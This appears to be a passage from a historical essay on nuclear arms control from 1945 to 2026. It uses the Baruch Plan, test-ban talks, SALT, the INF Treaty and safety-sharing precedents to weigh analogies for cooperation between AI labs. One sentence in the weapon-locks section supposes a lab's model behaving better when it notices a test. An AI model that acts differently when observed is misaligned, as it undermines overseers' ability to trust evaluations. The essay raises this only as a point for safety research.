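Bohr wanted talks to begin before the bomb had shown its power. Franck's group was closer to Sutskever's view, since it hoped that demonstrating the bomb without killing anyone would make an international agreement easier to reach. By 1950 Bohr was less hopeful that danger alone would lead countries to cooperate. He wrote that the failed negotiations had shown the need for "an atmosphere of greater confidence". He now wanted the countries that had pioneered the technology to make the first move towards openness.

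### A plan to own the dangerous parts

After Hiroshima, fear of the technology affected official policy. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, had taken a harder line but turned to cooperation when he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, recounts that the Soviets insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

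The State Department then asked five consultants to work out how international control might work. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report because the diplomat Dean Acheson led the committee that supervised the work.

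The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not work. Making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended to do with a legal factory. They would need to know as much as the engineers they were checking. A single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Even a country that meant to keep its word might start secret work because it suspected a neighbour of doing so.

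The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could produce bomb material, and it would research weapons itself so that no country could surprise it with a new method. Countries could keep their power stations and research reactors, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed was unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible. Inspection would become much simpler, because any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

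The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, because it would not have an army capable of defending them. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know that it might be preparing for war, and they could seize the plants on their own soil in response.

During the transition, the Authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants. It would not need to know how to build a bomb until the last stage. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants assured their American readers that if the plan broke down before the transition was complete, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read that assurance too.

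### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but let private companies mine and refine uranium. He also added punishments, telling the Commission on 14 June 1946, "Terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb" (excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Any country that broke the rules would certainly be punished, possibly by atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

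The first step in Baruch's plan was a survey that would include Soviet raw materials. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. He argued that Baruch was asking the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

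Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, then destroy their existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Committees would work out how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | A UN authority, which also runs mines and refineries | A UN authority, with private mining and refining | National governments |
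| First step | International control of uranium and thorium | A survey of raw materials | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| When American bombs go | Late in the transition, with no fixed date | After control is in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Left open | Certain, with no veto | Under national laws, with the veto kept |

The order of disarmament and inspection probably mattered more than the veto, though Baruch and Gromyko argued a great deal about the veto. If a great power broke the agreement and started building bombs, the only serious punishment would be war, which other countries could threaten with or without the Security Council's approval. The order determined which side would be exposed if the other backed out. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to reveal their secrets while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans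 to destroy their bombs before there was a working system for checking what the Soviets were doing.

Neither side changed its position much. That summer Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a franker conversation in October, when the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviets would refuse inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs. American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but did not consider concessions on the overall plan.

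On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until November 1949.

### How Hiroshima changed Stalin's plans

The Soviet Union had been working on atomic energy on a small scale since 1942. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentii Beria, his security chief, and began a crash programme to build the bomb. According to one second-hand account, Stalin told the people in charge that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power.

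The Soviet programme drew on both stolen and published information about the wartime American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet secret police also printed 30,000 translated copies of the Smyth Report, the US government's account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and cared intensely about secrecy, had supported publishing the report because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviets.

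In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show how closely Stalin followed the negotiations. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. Stalin soon approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway does not think this shows that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin was building his own bomb and wanted to stop the United States gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan while offering a respectable alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and that he understood Truman wouldn't either.

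According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin seems to have feared American possession of the bomb rather than its destructive power or an arms race, even though Hiroshima had made that power obvious to him. This is a serious problem for Sutskever's argument, because a demonstration that alarms scientists and the public may leave the person who decides afraid only of the rival. Hiroshima was also an attack by one of the rivals. A frightening accident that harmed both countries might have been easier to see as a common danger.

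### Was a deal ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control failed for several reasons, and that removing one would probably not have been enough to save it. They think better policymaking would not have saved it either, but that large changes in circumstances might have, such as two powers of equal strength or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

Stalin's aims are the most convincing single explanation for why the talks of 1946 failed, but they do not explain why the United States offered so little at the start. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them leverage and protected Europe while their own army shrank. They also expected to stay ahead, which made an arms race less frightening. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.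 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, had made a much more accurate forecast in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

The monopoly also left the two sides with little to trade, because the United States could give up bombs while the Soviet Union could only give up the chance to build them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that other scholars see the Soviet refusal as a reaction to a plan that would have locked in American dominance. When an agreement freezes the leader's advantage, everyone else may see it as permanent defeat, even if the leader sees it as safety.

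Inspection made the bargain harder still. Americans wanted enough access to be sure that there was no secret bomb programme, but the same access would have shown them where to attack. The Soviet worry about this was reasonable, because during the American monopoly several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union getting the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. These views are a precedent for Katzke and Futerman's argument that a country has reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project, although the United States never attacked. It had poor intelligence about Soviet sites and only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. It wanted to hide how few bombs it had, so openness was risky for the Americans as well.

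Distrust made all of this worse. The two governments quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans discovered Soviet atomic spying. But the other problems partly caused the distrust, and goodwill alone would probably not have persuaded Stalin to live without a bomb while Truman had one.

Historians still disagree about whether anyone missed a chance to cooperate. Bohr had urged Roosevelt to approach the Soviets in 1944, and Martin Sherwin gave more weight than most to Roosevelt's decision not to. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda. If so, nobody found out how Stalin would have answered a fairer offer, although evidence from Soviet archives suggests he would probably have refused.

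### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American planners had expected. The test ended the American monopoly, which had been one of the obstacles to agreement in 1946. Truman then had to decide whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and has no obvious upper limit on its power.

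The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American bombs, asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. At the end of October 1949 all eight members present opposed a crash programme, but they gave their reasons in two annexes.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex. They wrote that the United States should never build the weapon because it could become an instrument of genocide, and that holding back would set an example. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

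The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex, in which they called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, since a country would have to test the bomb and others would very likely detect the test. This avoided much of the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because detecting a test requires far less access to a country than finding secret factories.

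The Atomic Energy Commission's members split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, supported it, saying it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. This was the dispute over coming second that Jervis described. When Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he reportedly asked whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

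Truman did not offer the Soviets the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement not to test such weapons. The United States went ahead with the test on 1 November 1952. The device yielded about 10 megatons, some 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested its first true two-stage hydrogen bomb.

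Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought the Soviets would have pursued it even if the Americans had held back. His team had started work in 1948, and he wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. Herbert York, the first director of America's Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited anyway, because it had so many atomic bombs that it could have started its own programme after a Soviet test without falling dangerously behind.

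Both men may have been right, since restraint might have failed to stop the Soviets and still have done the Americans little harm. The untried pledge seems the better chance for restraint in these years, because each side could have checked it from a distance and dropped it if the other cheated. Stalin died in March 1953, between the first American test and the first Soviet one, so a delay would at least have given a different Soviet leader the chance to respond.

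### Sputnik and the missile gap

The arsenals grew quickly in these years. The American figures below come from declassified government records, while the Soviet figures after 1945 are outside estimates.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | about 650 |

The United States was far ahead in 1957, but many Americans did not feel that it was. In August the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and on 4 October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Anyone with a radio receiver could pick up Sputnik's signal. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a warhead to an American city, and no one had a defence against such an attack.

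In November the Gaither committee, appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower, called for a large expansion of missile forces and a national programme of fallout shelters. American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

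Eisenhower doubted the gap and resisted many demands for more spending, though he sped up missile programmes. Photographs from secret spy planes gave him some reason for doubt, but he could not publish them without revealing how he had got them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air, which would have exposed how few missiles he had.

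By September 1961 satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. The United States already had more. Kennedy had expanded the missile programme after taking office, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main land-based type. The imaginary missile gap helped drive that build-up, as did rivalry between the armed services and pressure from Congress.

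Sputnik was an achievement, but Americans could learn very little from it about how many missiles the Soviets had. Fear shaped their guesses, and Khrushchev had good reason not to correct them. AI demonstrations could mislead in the same way, since one impressive model reveals little about how many copies a rival can run or how far ahead its unreleased work is.

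## From the Cuban missile crisis to the nuclear treaties

In 1962 the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach American cities from its own territory. Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this and partly to protect Cuba's communist government from an American invasion. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and for six days the two governments were probably closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

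By August 1963, less than a year after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests. People who expect fear to make rivals cooperate cite this case more than any other.

### The crisis and the hotline

The worst day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Neither leader had ordered these incidents, and any of them could have started a war.

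Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy promised in public not to invade Cuba and in secret to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war had been "between one in three and even".

The two leaders had also struggled to reach each other. One of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to arrive, and he had his final answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line between the capitals. It carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think before replying. Arms control experts had suggested such a link before the crisis, but the governments acted only after it showed they needed one.

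The hotline is good evidence that a scare can lead rivals to talk and set up crisis channels, and it can be compared with the US-China channel for AI incidents. Both countries also sacrificed very little to set up the hotline, because neither gave up a weapon or a secret.

### Test-ban talks before Cuba

The test ban had a much longer history. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew later died. Scientists then found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones. By early 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had gathered more than 9,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against testing. People feared the technology itself, since fallout harmed them whichever country had set off the bomb.

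The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened test-ban talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing within days. Their moratorium was informal and had no inspectors, but it lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, but it did not resume testing at that point. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and had prepared its tests while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

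Widespread fear of fallout during this period was enough to produce a pause in testing but not a treaty. The pause ended suddenly, and the side that had prepared in secret got a head start.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks stalled over underground tests. A bomb that explodes in the air scatters radioactive debris, which other countries can collect from far away. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, and with the instruments of the time, scientists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviets, who depended on secrecy to hide their weaknesses, suspected that the inspections would be used for spying.

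According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections, and the Soviet Union countered with three in August 1960. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Two months later, it walked out of the three-power talks after 353 meetings.

The missile crisis revived the offer of inspections. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections and accept two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven, and neither side moved further. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator remembered saying eight to ten. American officials also disagreed among themselves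 about how many they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would catch at least one secret test about 27% of the time, and seven would do so about 53% of the time. Real inspectors would choose better, so the gap between three and seven visits doesn't look large enough to justify losing a treaty. But Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven was too few, and Khrushchev felt that he had already made a concession and received nothing for it.

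On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev abandoned inspections and proposed a ban that covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Arms Control Association says he chose this because it avoided the inspection problem. Each country could watch for violations from outside the other's borders, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested for hydrogen bomb tests in 1949. According to ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy, the three powers opened talks in Moscow on 15 July and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later, on 5 August.

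### Did the crisis produce the treaty?

The best evidence that the crisis helped bring about the test ban is that the Soviets had refused nearly the same deal before. Western governments had offered a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, in 1961 and again in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev accepted less than a year after the last refusal. The terms had hardly changed, so his circumstances or opinions must have changed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the crisis, after which Kennedy and Khrushchev began to discuss a test ban in private letters.

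But other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had carried out 138 tests in 1961 and 1962, so it had less need for further tests in the atmosphere. It was also quarrelling openly with China, which was close to its first bomb and opposed the treaty. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow arguing with Soviet leaders in the same month as the test-ban talks. Kennedy wanted to hold back the Chinese programme and had his negotiator, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about it.

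The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to accept a bargain that diplomats had already worked out. They still did not trust each other enough to allow inspections, so they left the part that needed inspections out of the treaty. If frightened labs or governments behave the same way, they will sign the agreements that are easiest to check rather than the ones that would reduce the danger most.

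### What the treaty left alone

Underground testing increased after the treaty, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes. The treaty allowed these tests provided only that radioactive debris did not leave the testing country's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests came after 1963. The American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty, and Kennedy promised them one. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

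The missile crisis also convinced Soviet leaders that they must never again be so far behind the United States. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly warned an American official soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. Some of the missiles the Soviet Union built in the following years were already in development before the crisis, but the crisis gave Khrushchev's government another reason to arm, even as it made him want a test ban.

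The official American figures below come from the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads. The Soviet Union never published its numbers. The 1962 estimate is from CNDP India's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, and the estimate for the Soviet peak is from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The current estimates are from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date.

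| Warheads | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 | about 3,300 |
| Peak | 31,255 (1967) | about 40,700 (1986) |
| Start of 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

The bottom row leaves out retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement, which would bring the totals to about 5,000 and 5,400.

The Soviet arsenal grew roughly twelvefold in the 24 years after the crisis. The American arsenal peaked early and then shrank by about a quarter before 1986, mostly because the armed forces retired old short-range and air-defence weapons. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the world's reductions came in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended and each side feared the other less, though nuclear weapons were no less destructive than before. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty.

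### SALT I and the warheads it did not count

On 26 May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that set the first limits on the weapons themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and the two countries lowered the limit to one in 1974. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

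The ABM Treaty dealt directly with a security dilemma. A country that can stop most incoming missiles might feel safe enough to attack first, so its rival builds more missiles to get through. The United States and the Soviet Union removed one reason to build more missiles by giving up most of their defences against them. These defences were also expensive and did not work very well, which made them easier to give up.

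Each side could use satellites to check the other's compliance with both agreements, because missile silos and radar stations are large and hard to hide. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, and SALT I put no limit on multiple warheads that could each hit a different target. The United States had begun to deploy them in 1970, and it eventually had 550 Minuteman III missiles. Each counted as one launcher but could carry up to three warheads, for a total of 1,650. The Soviet Union first tested similar missiles in 1973.

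Verification was not the only obstacle to a ban on multiple warheads. In 1970 each side proposed a version that suited itself. The Americans wanted to stop testing, which would have kept the Soviets from catching up, and they also asked for inspectors. The Soviets wanted to stop production and deployment but allow tests, so that they could master the technology first. Neither proposal appealed to the other side, and the Pentagon was reluctant to give up its lead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead.

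The American stockpile grew by about 2,000 warheads in the two years after SALT I, according to the NNSA. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, note that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads and have not covered short-range weapons or those in storage. An AI limit that counted only easily visible things, such as large data centres, could similarly push developers to get more out of each centre.

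### Keeping the bomb from other countries

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. In 1963 Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. China's first test, in October 1964, added to these fears. The United States dropped a plan to share a nuclear-armed fleet with its European allies, which removed the main Soviet objection to a deal.

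The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Countries that had not tested a bomb before 1967 promised never to get one and accepted international inspections of their nuclear plants. In return they got help with nuclear power. The five existing nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required sacrifices and real inspections, but most of the sacrifices were made by countries other than the two superpowers, which accepted no limit on their own arsenals. The superpowers also didn't need to trust each other much, since each would have wanted to stop new nuclear powers even if the other had done nothing. The treaty has done well by Kennedy's standard, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal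 in 2003. Leading AI developers could similarly agree to keep dangerous capabilities away from newcomers while still racing each other.

Countries without nuclear weapons have grown impatient with their side of the bargain. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

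### Rules for warships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and often maneuvered dangerously. An American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 set rules for encounters between US and Soviet naval ships. Ships must signal before they manoeuvre, and must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other or shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. Naval officers from the two countries also meet regularly in private to go through complaints.

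The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or where its ships could sail, so there was little to gain by cheating. If a captain broke a rule, the other side could see it, and its own captains could do the same the next day. The two navies kept talking through the worst years of the 1980s, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. It grew out of a modest fear, that a careless officer might start a war nobody wanted, and it is a good precedent for rivals who want to avoid accidents while they go on competing.

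### The war scare of 1983

By 1983 relations were very bad again. In March President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a programme to build missile defences in space. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which staff practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

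Some historians believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had its agents looking for signs of an attack. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, later wrote that Soviet air units had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

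The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in 1997 that reports like Gordievsky's helped change Reagan's policy. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a much friendlier speech about the common interests of ordinary Americans and Russians. Four years after the exercise, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

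The historian Simon Miles rejects the first part of this story. In a 2020 article based largely on records from the Soviet Union and its allies, he argued that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise, that the Soviet warning system was unfinished, and that no senior Soviet leader expected an attack. Soviet air units might have gone on alert as a routine precaution. Other critics doubt that Reagan changed course in late 1983. He had already written a personal letter to Brezhnev in 1981 and met the Soviet ambassador in February 1983 to explore better relations, and he had hated nuclear weapons for years.

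Miles may be right about Moscow and Fischer still right about Washington, since Reagan could have reacted to a Soviet fear that his advisers had exaggerated. If he did, he was responding to the discovery that his own country frightened its rival, not to the power of the weapons, which he already understood. A leader who sees this can try to ease a security dilemma instead of assuming that the other side knows he is peaceful and reading its preparations as aggression.

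The Able Archer scare explains very little of the INF Treaty. Twelve days after the exercise ended, the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. The talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. He wanted to cut military spending, and he said the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 had shown him what a nuclear war would be like. Chernobyl may be the better example of fear of the technology, because the Soviet Union had no rival to blame for the disaster.

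The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of missile factories, although Moscow had once refused to allow more than three inspections a year. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the still-legal SS-25, so inspectors used a device that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes this method and warns that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on every side would accept.

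### The end of New START

In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time. The United States later left two earlier treaties, the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It also complained that the INF Treaty left China free to build as many of these missiles as it liked.

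New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two countries stopped exchanging data. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia offered to stay within the main limits as long as the United States did. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial that is very critical of him. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

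The main obstacles to an extension were the war in Ukraine and American worries about China, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Equal limits with Russia are less attractive to American planners who think they may have to deter Russia and China at once. China has little reason to accept a cap while its arsenal is about a sixth the size of America's or Russia's. Perry World House finds that governments are responding to the growing nuclear danger by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, the opposite of how Sutskever expects them to respond to AI.

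On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the three leaders' statement included no steps to limit their arsenals. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000.

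## Rivals that shared safety knowledge, from warheads to airlines

Rivals who refuse to give up a weapon may still help each other avoid accidents with it. American officials told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons while both countries were building thousands more warheads. Competing companies have also shared safety knowledge about reactors, chemicals and aircraft. Sutskever expects AI labs to do something similar.

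### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied jets loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Some early models were little more than combination locks, while later ones sit deep inside the weapon and disable it after several wrong guesses.

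The United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that destroyed both countries. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan. American officials wanted the Soviets to hear the idea and the case for it, but they kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own. Its leaders had always worried about officers acting without orders, so they might have added them without American help.

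In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with such locks, and the United States refused. Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China had been eager to learn from American nuclear scientists ever since the two countries resumed contact in the 1970s. Hecker was running the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when American and Chinese laboratories began a cautious exchange about guarding nuclear material. The exchange collapsed at the end of the 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

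In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains these different outcomes partly by how complicated the technology was. Ding argues that a simple idea is easy to pass on. An official can mention the idea of a coded lock for bombs in a speech, and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. A complicated safety device depends on practical know-how that engineers mostly pick up by working together, and explaining the device can reveal how the weapon works. Hatz notes that in Ding's cases, sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

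American and Russian weapons scientists had that trust for a while. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years on guarding Russian nuclear material. Most of this work ended in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea.

Ding has only a few cases, and politics could explain some of the pattern. The United States shared the idea of locks with an enemy that could destroy it but refused details to China, a much weaker country where it may have feared an accident less. Still, the distinction between sharing an idea and sharing its details is useful for AI. One lab can warn another in a sentence that its own model behaves better when it notices a test. A method for detecting this from the model's internal workings may be much harder to share without revealing how the lab built the model.

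Better locks also have a drawback, because a leader who trusts them may be more willing to send weapons close to the front. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, a partial safety fix could likewise make rivals deploy sooner.

The United States and China resumed cooperation on nuclear security and in 2016 opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official contacts. Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

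### Two treaties within five months of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after fallout had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant over 1,000 kilometres away. In May Gorbachev called for an international warning system.

By 26 September, diplomats at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, had finished two treaties. One requires a country to give prompt warning of any nuclear accident whose radiation could harm people across a border, including when and where it happened and what is known about the release. The other sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident, but doesn't require anyone to provide it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both on the first day they were open for signature.

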